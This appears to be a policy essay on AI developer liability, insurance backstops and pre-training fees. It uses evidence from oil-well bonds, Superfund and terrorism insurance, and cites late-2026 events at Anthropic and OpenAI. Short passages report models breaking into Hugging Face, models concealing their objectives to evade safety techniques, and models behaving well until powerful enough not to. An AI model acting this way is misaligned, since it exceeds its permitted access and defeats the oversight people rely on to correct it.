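The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. When a subsidiary couldn't pay, courts in some regions held its parent company liable if the parent controlled the subsidiary or had the power to. Courts elsewhere held parents liable only in narrow circumstances, such as fraud. In 1998, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent was now liable as an operator only if it had helped run the polluting site itself; ordinary supervision of the subsidiary was no longer enough.

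The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some regions and changed little in others. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two groups of regions, controlling for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than plants in the other regions.

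The plants seem to have become less careful without getting bigger. They made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Akey and Appel found no measurable change in output or employment, and suggest that the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so avoiding them doesn't make each extra unit cheaper to produce. AI may differ because a developer's expected losses can grow with every customer it adds.

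The study's main weakness is that plants report their own emissions. The government fines them for false reports but not for high emissions, and an official audit found that most industries' figures were within 3 percent of the inspectors'. Misreporting could explain the result only if plants in the affected regions had started to report differently after the ruling. The study also can't show what would happen if liability were the only restraint, because another federal law still regulated how working plants disposed of waste.

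This is the closest evidence on what might happen if an AI developer moved its riskiest work into a separate company. The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries less able to pay, as the judgment-proof theory predicts. The effect is modest, but the average Superfund cleanup costs only about $43 million. A developer that could escape a bill for tens of billions of dollars would gain much more from the same protection.

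### Damage caps and compulsory insurance

Evidence on liability caps comes mostly from medicine, where many American states limit what injured patients can recover for pain and suffering. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared five states that adopted such caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that adopted no new caps. They reported in 2022 that preventable hospital injuries gradually became more common after the caps. But in 2016 Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena used a national survey of hospital records and found that care didn't get worse after states adopted caps.

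The disagreement may be partly due to who pays the damages. A doctor's insurer usually does, so a cap may save the doctor very little. A cap on an AI developer's liability would affect the developer more directly if it paid its own losses. Akey and Appel also cite earlier research that associates strict liability with fewer environmental accidents, which supports the idea that companies respond when they owe more.

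Compulsory insurance can have the opposite effect from the Texas bonds. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied traffic deaths in American states from 1970 to 1998, when many states began to require car insurance, and found in 2004 that wider coverage led to more deaths. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits between drivers, increased deaths by about 6 percent. Other research on no-fault laws has found no effect, and it is hard to rule out other differences between the states that adopted them and those that didn't.

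The contrast likely arises because a company that issues a bond can normally recover what it pays from the producer, while a car insurer can't recover the cost of an ordinary claim from its customer. The Texas rule therefore added a payer without relieving producers of their losses. Bonds would keep AI developers' own assets at risk in the same way, while compulsory insurance might not.

### What the terrorism study measured

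Trout and colleagues take their evidence of moral hazard in the terrorism insurance program from *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011). That study examined insurers rather than the businesses they insured.

Insurers normally try to avoid having too much at stake with any one customer. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky compared ordinary property insurance, which had no government support, with terrorism insurance, which the government reinsured for free above a deductible. Insurers had spread their terrorism risk much less widely.

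Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), in *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, matched 421 large companies with the 15 insurers that covered them in 2007. Insurers charged higher rates for property policies that were large relative to the insurer's business, but didn't do so for terrorism policies. This may be because the government provided free reinsurance for terrorism and would bear part of a concentrated loss, or because its program required insurers to offer terrorism cover, which left them less freedom to spread the risk.

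The data come from one broker's large clients after the program had begun, and they can't distinguish between these explanations. The 2011 study calls its evidence "tentative". It also doesn't measure whether building owners hired fewer guards or put up fewer barriers because they were insured, so it can't show that a backstop makes insured companies less careful.

A public layer above private AI insurance could make insurers careless about covering thousands of businesses that all use the same model, because they would expect the government to pay most of the bill if it failed. Kunreuther and Michel-Kerjan (2007), in *Evaluating The Effectiveness of Terrorism Risk Financing Solutions*, warned that large insurers could exploit the US terrorism insurance program and leave losses to taxpayers and policyholders. Charging insurers more for public cover when their customers depend on the same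 few models would reduce this problem.

### Two readings of cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on the example of cyber insurance in a 2025 Lawfare article that Trout quotes, and conclude that liability insurers are unlikely to set prices that encourage companies to make AI safer. Cyber insurers long relied on annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security. A careless company could give reassuring answers, and even an honest one could become less secure before the next questionnaire.

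After attacks, some cyber insurers supplied lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the customer. This could reduce the customer's legal bill but leave the customer open to the same attack.

Trout agrees that this happened but thinks the market has improved. Insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and get security information from cloud providers. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as having users confirm their identity in more than one way at login. This is good evidence that insurers can make customers install particular safeguards, but weaker evidence that insurers have reduced breaches, because neither side has as clean a comparison as the one in Texas.

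The skeptics' reading is more worrying for AI, even if Trout is right about the recent improvement. It took cyber insurers many years of frequent and mostly survivable losses to learn which safeguards to require. Insurers in a new AI market might have to cover catastrophic risks before they had learned what to require.

### Which decisions changed?

The studies provide much better evidence about care than about the size of accidents.

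| Evidence | Care | Size of a single accident | Amount of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas bonds | Fewer violations, partly because careless companies left | Not measured | Small producers shrank or left; larger ones took over most of their production |
| Protection for parent companies | Fewer pollution controls | Not measured | No measurable change |
| Caps on medical damages | Studies disagree | Not measured | Not the main question |
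| Free terrorism reinsurance | Building owners' care not measured | Insurers' potential losses were more concentrated | Not measured |
| Cyber insurance | Insurers now require some safeguards | Not measured | Not measured |

Blowouts in Texas became less frequent, but Boomhower's figures don't show whether those that still happened did less damage. Akey and Appel measured how much waste plants released, but not how well the plants contained large spills. The argument that coinsurance would make an AI developer limit the damage once an accident has begun therefore rests on theory.

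The evidence suggests that greater exposure to loss can affect which companies do the work more than how much work is done. Boomhower found that Texas lost some high-cost production whose harm may have exceeded its benefits, but most of the small producers' output moved to other companies. Looking only at the companies that shrank would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect on the industry.

### From oil wells to frontier models

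None of the main 2025 and 2026 papers on AI liability and insurance discussed here measures how AI developers respond to liability. They rely on economic theory and experience in other industries. Their proposals could be right, but their predictions about developers' behavior are untested.

A good test would be difficult to design. There are only a few frontier developers and they sell throughout the United States, so a liability law in one large state could affect all of them at once and leave no comparison group. Counting accidents would not help either, because the five developers in the pool example would together cause a $50 billion accident only about once every 40 years. Even if a new law halved that rate, researchers would need centuries of data to be confident that it had worked.

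Researchers could instead study what developers do before an accident. Akey and Appel could separate care from activity because American plants must report both their pollution controls and changes in their production. A law could require AI developers to report how long they tested each model, which safeguards they used and how much computing power went into training. Researchers could then see whether a larger retention led to more testing, smaller training runs or neither. Developers might learn to look good on these measures, but collecting the data would still be better than waiting for catastrophes.

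Firms may respond less to the risk of rare catastrophes than to the losses in these studies. Every oil well eventually needs plugging, so a Texas producer could be sure it would have to pay. An AI developer's managers can ignore a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of disaster for their whole careers and probably never see one. Trout argues that insurance can improve care most for catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because companies are especially likely to neglect those risks. The argument is plausible but assumes that an insurer takes the danger seriously and can afford to cover it.

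The Texas bonds worked partly because the losses were small enough for private companies to guarantee. Boomhower puts the damage from an abandoned well at very roughly $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. No private company could guarantee the losses from a trillion-dollar AI accident, so a bonding rule could reproduce the Texas incentives only for much smaller accidents.

Fast-growing companies might respond differently from drillers or chemical plants. The smallest fifth of Texas producers each had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so even a cheap bond could drive them out. A frontier developer with billions of dollars from investors could pay a large premium and keep expanding. But Akey and Appel found that pollution rose mainly at plants whose parents were close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. One explanation they offer is that these companies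 cut spending on pollution controls to meet more urgent needs for cash. An AI start-up that needed money for its next model might cut its safety budget for the same reason, even if it wasn't close to bankruptcy.

The lack of a loss history is probably a bigger obstacle to pricing the risk than to simply exposing developers to loss. A developer that must pay the first $10 billion of damage has a reason to be careful even if no insurer can estimate the risk. Setting a price takes more information. Texas bond sellers could check how a producer had treated its earlier wells. An AI insurer can test a model directly, which Trout points out is much cheaper than stress-testing a nuclear plant, but it would still have to learn which test results predict disasters.

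## Would developers bear enough of the loss to change how they scale?

Suppose a backstop law makes the invented developer pay the first $10 billion of any loss (its retention) and 10 percent of anything above that. The government pays victims the rest and has strict recourse, so it can bill the developer for whatever it paid. A developer that broke a serious safety rule also forfeits its cover. The table shows how each of the three possible accidents would use up the developer's $100 billion in assets.

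| Damage | Retention | 10% share | Recourse or forfeiture | Developer's total | Taxpayers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing | nothing | $2 billion | nothing |
| $50 billion | $10 billion | $4 billion | $36 billion | $50 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $90 billion of the $99 billion owed | nothing left to take | $100 billion | $900 billion |

With the retention alone, the developer's expected loss is $100 million a year. The 10 percent share raises it to $210 million, and strict recourse raises it further to $390 million, the same as with no backstop. Forfeiture adds nothing, because it would take the same $36 billion as recourse. If the government had to prove fault and did so 60 percent of the time, the expected loss would be $318 million.

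Together, the four features can undo the moral hazard that the backstop created, but they can't expose the developer to all of society's expected loss. That loss is $1.29 billion a year, and $0.9 billion of it is damage that the developer could never have paid for.

### Where the features get in each other's way

Strict recourse makes the developer more careful about the $50 billion accident, but it weakens the incentive that coinsurance creates to contain the trillion-dollar one. With only the retention and the 10 percent share, halving the damage from the trillion-dollar accident saves the developer $41 million a year. Under strict recourse, halving the damage would save it nothing, because it would owe the remaining $500 billion in full and still go bankrupt.

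Forfeiture would similarly cost the developer nothing after the trillion-dollar accident, because the retention and the coinsurance share would already have taken all its money.

Congress could avoid the first conflict by limiting recourse to the first $50 billion of damage and charging a 5 percent share above that. The developer would pay for all the damage from the $50 billion accident and $97.5 billion of the damage from the trillion-dollar one. Its expected loss would be about $388 million, almost as much as under full strict recourse, and it would again gain from containing the trillion-dollar accident, by $25 million a year. But the developer would have to find $50 billion after a medium-sized accident, and officials would have to make it pay.

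Only the industry pool and shareholder liability would bring in much money from outside the company. Even the pool relies partly on developers' own assets, because a developer that has just paid $8 billion toward a rival's accident has $8 billion less to compensate its own victims. Deferring an executive's pay matters only for how it affects her decisions.

### What the real companies can afford

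The hypothetical developer is worth $300 billion, which is small by late 2026 standards. Anthropic went public on November 19 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion. Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of the year at $33.2 billion, roughly 13 times what it was a year earlier. About half of the $33.2 billion came in the third quarter.

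Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for those nine months. Net losses are a poor guide to what a developer could pay victims, because they can include accounting charges that use no cash. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's reported operating loss for 2025 at $20.9 billion, on revenue of $13.1 billion, and its net loss at $60.4 billion.

Much of the spending goes to computing. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists Anthropic's reported commitments as of June: $1.25 billion a month to xAI, more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business, and a chip lease of about $36 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) says that Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its own expansion and that Anthropic's lead over its rivals could be fleeting.

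A $10 billion retention would be less than 0.6 percent of Anthropic's market value, or eight months of payments under the xAI contract. But a court can't seize market value, and after a catastrophe the victims might find that the company holds mostly long-term contracts and rented chips.

Fixed commitments also make waiting more expensive. Six weeks of the xAI contract costs Anthropic about $1.7 billion whether or not it trains anything, although it can use the chips to serve customers or do safety research while it waits.

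### When does a delay pay?

A developer that cares only about money will delay a model if the fall in its own expected loss is greater than the profit and position it gives up:

r × E > G + q × V

E is the developer's expected loss from the model, and r is the fraction of it that the delay would remove. G is the profit the developer loses while waiting. V is the value of being ahead, and q is how much the delay raises the chance of losing that lead.

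Suppose the invented developer could test its model for six more weeks, which would halve the chance of each of the three accidents in the model's first year. Waiting would cost it $30 million in profit and add 5 percentage points to the chance that a rival overtakes it. The table shows how much the lead would have to be worth for the developer to refuse to wait.

| What the developer bears | Saving from the delay | Most valuable lead it would risk | The same, if every accident is ten times likelier |
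|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion retention, free cover above | $50 million | $0.4 billion | $9.4 billion |
| $10 billion retention and 10% share | $105 million | $1.5 billion | $20.4 billion |
| $50 billion retention, free cover above | $170 million | $2.8 billion | $33.4 billion |
| Retention, share and strict recourse | $195 million | $3.3 billion | $38.4 billion |
| All the damage to society | $645 million | $12.3 billion | $128.4 billion |

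The developer's owners expect $200 billion in future profits. If the lead accounts for a tenth of that, it is worth $20 billion. The developer then won't wait under any of these rules unless accidents are much more likely than in the example. It wouldn't wait even if it could be made to pay for all the damage it caused.

Paying for all the damage is supposed to give a company the right incentives, but it fails to in that last result because the lead is worth much more to the developer than to society. If the developer falls behind, a rival sells a similar model to the same customers, so the rival gains most of what the developer loses. Liability doesn't correct for what a company gains by taking business from somebody else, because it only makes the company pay for the harm it does.

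If every developer waits, however, none loses a lead, so q is zero and the delay is worthwhile whenever it saves a developer more than the $30 million in lost profit. It does so even under the weakest rule in the table. A modest retention might therefore persuade developers to accept a delay that binds all of them, even though full liability might not persuade one to wait alone.

The same comparison applies to permanent growth. Even under strict recourse, the hypothetical developer would double in scale to earn another $800 million a year. Accidents would have to be just over twice as likely as in the example to deter it. They would have to be almost four times as likely with only the retention and the 10 percent share, and eight times as likely with the retention alone.

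Suppose a six-week delay reduced Anthropic's value by 1 percent, or $17.5 billion. A $50 billion accident would cost the company $14 billion under the retention and 10 percent share, so the delay wouldn't pay even if it prevented an accident that was otherwise certain. A trillion-dollar accident would cost the company $109 billion under the same terms, so the delay would have to cut the chance of one by 16 percentage points to break even.

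If that accident instead destroyed the company, shareholders would lose the whole $1.75 trillion, and a cut of one percentage point would be enough. Anthropic's owners would lose about 16 times as much from the company's collapse as the most they would pay under a retention and a 10 percent share. A backstop that kept the company in business would remove the larger deterrent.

### Would an $80 billion reserve change anything?

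Trout doubts in his 2025 article that money at this scale would change how the people in charge act. He asks whether Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He thinks they wouldn't, even if the figure were $80 billion.

Trout concludes that the race between developers distorts their behavior more than being judgment-proof does. He says this surprised him, because he and Weil had both argued earlier that judgment-proofness was the industry's main problem. The usual model counts only a company's present assets, but industry leaders say the race to human-level AI will decide the fate of humanity, and Trout thinks we should assume they mean it.

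Even in a race, developers have a commercial reason to stop their models from inventing facts, because customers won't give important work to a model that makes things up. But preventing a very unlikely catastrophe wins few customers. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks, Trout points to reports that leading companies have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

Trout's ranking of the two problems depends heavily on the figure of $20 billion, though. He chose it because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. As he observes, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could pay $20 billion but not $1 trillion. He may be right that judgment-proofness matters less for accidents that insurers could cover, but a public backstop exists for larger ones.

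The thought experiment is also a weaker test of deterrence than it seems. A company that holds $80 billion in reserve still owns the money, and if it could already lose that much in court, the reserve barely changes what it has at stake. A good test would be to consider what Altman or Musk would do if an accident could cost the company another $80 billion.

A reserve could also slow a developer because the developer can't spend that money on chips. An $80 billion reserve would be more than twice what OpenAI spent in 2025. With the same 4 and 10 percent returns as in the escrow example, it would cost a developer $4.8 billion a year, over a third of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Even if it didn't change how the chief executive thought about accidents, a requirement that large might well delay a training run, though it would affect Google much less.

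### Investors, lenders and boards

Chief executives don't decide alone how to scale, and the people who finance a developer may care more about a large bill than its founder does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus of existential risks to humanity and says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that the company has promised to cover some losses without any cap.

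Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had expected to charge $70 to $78 a share but sold them at $83, and trading opened at $111.50. This is fairly strong evidence that a general warning of uninsured catastrophe doesn't deter investors. It is weaker evidence about a specific statutory debt, which analysts could include in their forecasts. But the amounts would still be small, since even the invented developer's full expected loss is only 0.13 percent of its value each year.

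Lenders are more likely than shareholders to push a developer to scale cautiously. A shareholder can make many times her money if the developer beats its rivals, while a lender earns only interest and so has more reason to worry about bankruptcy. Ranking the government's recourse claim ahead of lenders' claims would add to that worry. The effect would be greatest for developers that borrow heavily and least for Google, which has large profits from other businesses.

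Boards could also restrain a developer, but a board that answers to shareholders faces the same break-even. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that delaying or withholding a model for further safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A director who wanted to delay a model would have to argue that the danger outweighed this competitive harm.

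### Precautions that cost less than a lead

Trout's skepticism is much more convincing about scaling than about ordinary precautions. Most safeguards don't require a developer to give up its lead, so V doesn't enter the comparison and quite small changes in exposure can matter. The hypothetical developer still refuses the $60 million safeguard with the retention alone or with the 10 percent share added, but it buys the safeguard under strict recourse. It would also buy it if recourse succeeded 60 percent of the time, because the safeguard would then save it $89 million a year.

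Staffing decisions could change too. Suppose the developer could halve the chance of every accident by moving 100 engineers to safety work, and each engineer would otherwise earn it $1 million a year. The move would cost $100 million. It would save the developer only $50 million with the retention alone, but $105 million with the 10 percent share, slightly more than it would cost.

The same law could lead a developer to improve its monitoring and access controls while scaling as fast as before. The public would be safer only if those safeguards reduced risk by more than scaling increased it. If safeguards halve the risk from each model but the number of models triples, the public faces more risk even though the developer is more careful.

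### If accidents are likely

The accident chances in the example are invented, and some people who run AI companies think the real ones are much higher. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

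Liability could affect how the invented developer scales if its next model had a 5 percent chance of causing a $300 billion accident of that kind and a six-week delay would halve that chance. With the retention and 10 percent share, the accident would cost the developer $39 billion. The delay would save it an expected $975 million, enough to justify risking a lead worth almost $19 billion. Under strict recourse, the accident would cost it all $100 billion, and the delay would justify risking a lead worth up to $49 billion.

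This is the best reply to Trout, but it works only if managers believe the high estimate and think that waiting would reduce the danger. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous may also think it matters enormously who builds it first. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. Yet Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI before democracies do. A higher estimate of the danger can therefore raise V as well as E.

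Hopes of ordinary commercial success also raise V. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that before its share sale Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Such figures are partly salesmanship, but a tenth of a percent of that market would be $30 billion in revenue. A developer that believed the figure would accept a lot of liability for a slightly better chance of leading.

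### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, 11 days after the share sale, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wanted time to strengthen security and improve alignment, and that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models, mostly to alignment. Customers could still use its existing models.

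Amodei called the six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same passage, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time.

The delay counts against a simple version of the racing argument, since a leading developer slowed down without knowing whether its rivals would do the same. It also gives little support to the idea that liability slows developers, because Amodei attributed the decision to security and alignment, not to damages that Anthropic might have to pay. No backstop protected the company, so its owners had a financial reason for caution, but nobody outside can tell how much that mattered to the people who decided.

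Anthropic may also have had other motives, though its stated reasons could still be true. In the same essay, Amodei proposes federal rules that would slow every frontier developer, and he says Anthropic's own steps show that it believes in them. A company that has already delayed can argue for such rules more persuasively, and it would gain if they then bound its competitors. The share sale had also just raised a great deal of money, which made a six-week delay easier to afford.

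OpenAI had slowed down for a different reason that summer. Altman said the company had been forced to pause its own training after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This near catastrophe seems to have influenced him more than any legal bill had, but a policy that relies on that effect is hard to build because a near catastrophe has to happen first.

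Both companies chose to slow down and could choose to speed up again. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that developers needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify. Downes quotes a statement in which Anthropic had said that a pause by one company would mostly change which company was in front. Anthropic accepted some loss of position in November, but a longer delay would have raised q in the break-even, and at some point even a cautious company would start again.

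### When nobody is left to collect

A developer can be made to pay after harm only if there are surviving victims, a working court and a company with money. The worst outcomes that AI developers warn about would leave none of these. If an AI system killed everyone, the hypothetical developer would pay nothing toward its retention, share or recourse debt, so even a tenfold increase by Congress would not strengthen anyone's incentive to prevent that outcome.

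The people running the developer would still risk losing their own lives, which is a stronger motive for caution than losing money. But that motive is the same with or without a backstop, and it doesn't reflect the risk to everyone else. In this extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, an executive who accepts a one-in-1,000 chance of dying in return for a very large gain may be making a reasonable choice for herself while imposing the same risk on billions of people who gain much less.

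Trout points out in his 2024 paper that governments are also judgment-proof against existential risks, so their promise to pay would fail too. The same would be partly true of lesser disasters, because a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy would also reduce the tax revenue meant to pay victims.

In his later article, Trout argues, much as Weil does, that precautions against survivable accidents should also make the worst ones less likely. This is reasonable for precautions such as guarding a model's weights, since a thief could use stolen weights for an attack of any size. The argument is weaker when a model behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Nolan reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, describes its models as getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and says its ability to measure alignment may decline.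 If the worst accidents come without smaller ones first, a developer could prevent every kind of accident it had paid for in the past and still be unprepared for the worst ones.

### Charging before training

A charge that the developer pays before a training run doesn't have this weakness, because the government collects it before an accident can kill anyone. Suppose the invented developer has a $10 billion retention and pays a fee equal to the expected damage above it, as Trout proposed in 2024. The fee would be $1.19 billion a year. Doubling in scale would then cost the developer another $1.29 billion, with $1.19 billion in fees and $100 million in expected losses within the retention. That is more than the $800 million it would earn from doubling, so it wouldn't expand. No combination of payments after an accident could produce this result without money from outside the company.

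The fee also affects managers who ignore unlikely disasters, because they can't overlook a bill for $1.19 billion. The developer's wealth matters less, because a start-up with $1 billion in assets would owe the same fee for the same risk and couldn't train the model unless its investors thought the model was worth the fee.

The fee's effect depends on the experts' estimate of how likely accidents are. If they thought accidents were a tenth as likely as they really are, the fee would be $119 million. Doubling in scale would then cost the developer $219 million in fees and expected losses, so it would expand. Payments after harm don't require this estimate, so a sensible law would use both, with the retention and recourse covering losses the developer can pay and the fee covering losses it can't.

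A fee wouldn't end the race either. A developer that paid for all the damage it was expected to cause would still refuse the six-week delay in the earlier example if its lead were worth $20 billion. But if every developer's fee fell when it waited for further testing, rivals would also have a reason to wait, so a developer that delayed would be less likely to lose its place. Liability has some of this effect too, but much less on developers that are already judgment-proof, which may have the most to gain from rushing.

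For extinction, the calculation fails in a different way, because the fee can become too large for any company to pay. Suppose an agency valued each life at $10 million and counted only the roughly 340 million people in the United States. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all of them would add $3.4 billion to the fee, more than four times what the invented developer would earn by doubling in scale. A one-in-1,000 chance would add $3.4 trillion, almost twice what Anthropic is worth. Amodei's own estimate of 10 to 25 percent would add $340 trillion to $850 trillion.

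Informed people disagree about these chances by much more than a factor of 1,000, so the fee would be either trivial or impossible to pay, depending on whose estimate the agency used. By choosing an estimate, the agency would in effect decide whether to allow the training run, and it might as well do so openly. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants the law to block developers from training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Regulators could apply such a rule without putting a price on human life or relying on a solvent defendant. But they would still have to judge when the safeguards were good enough, and developers would still have a strong incentive to say they were.
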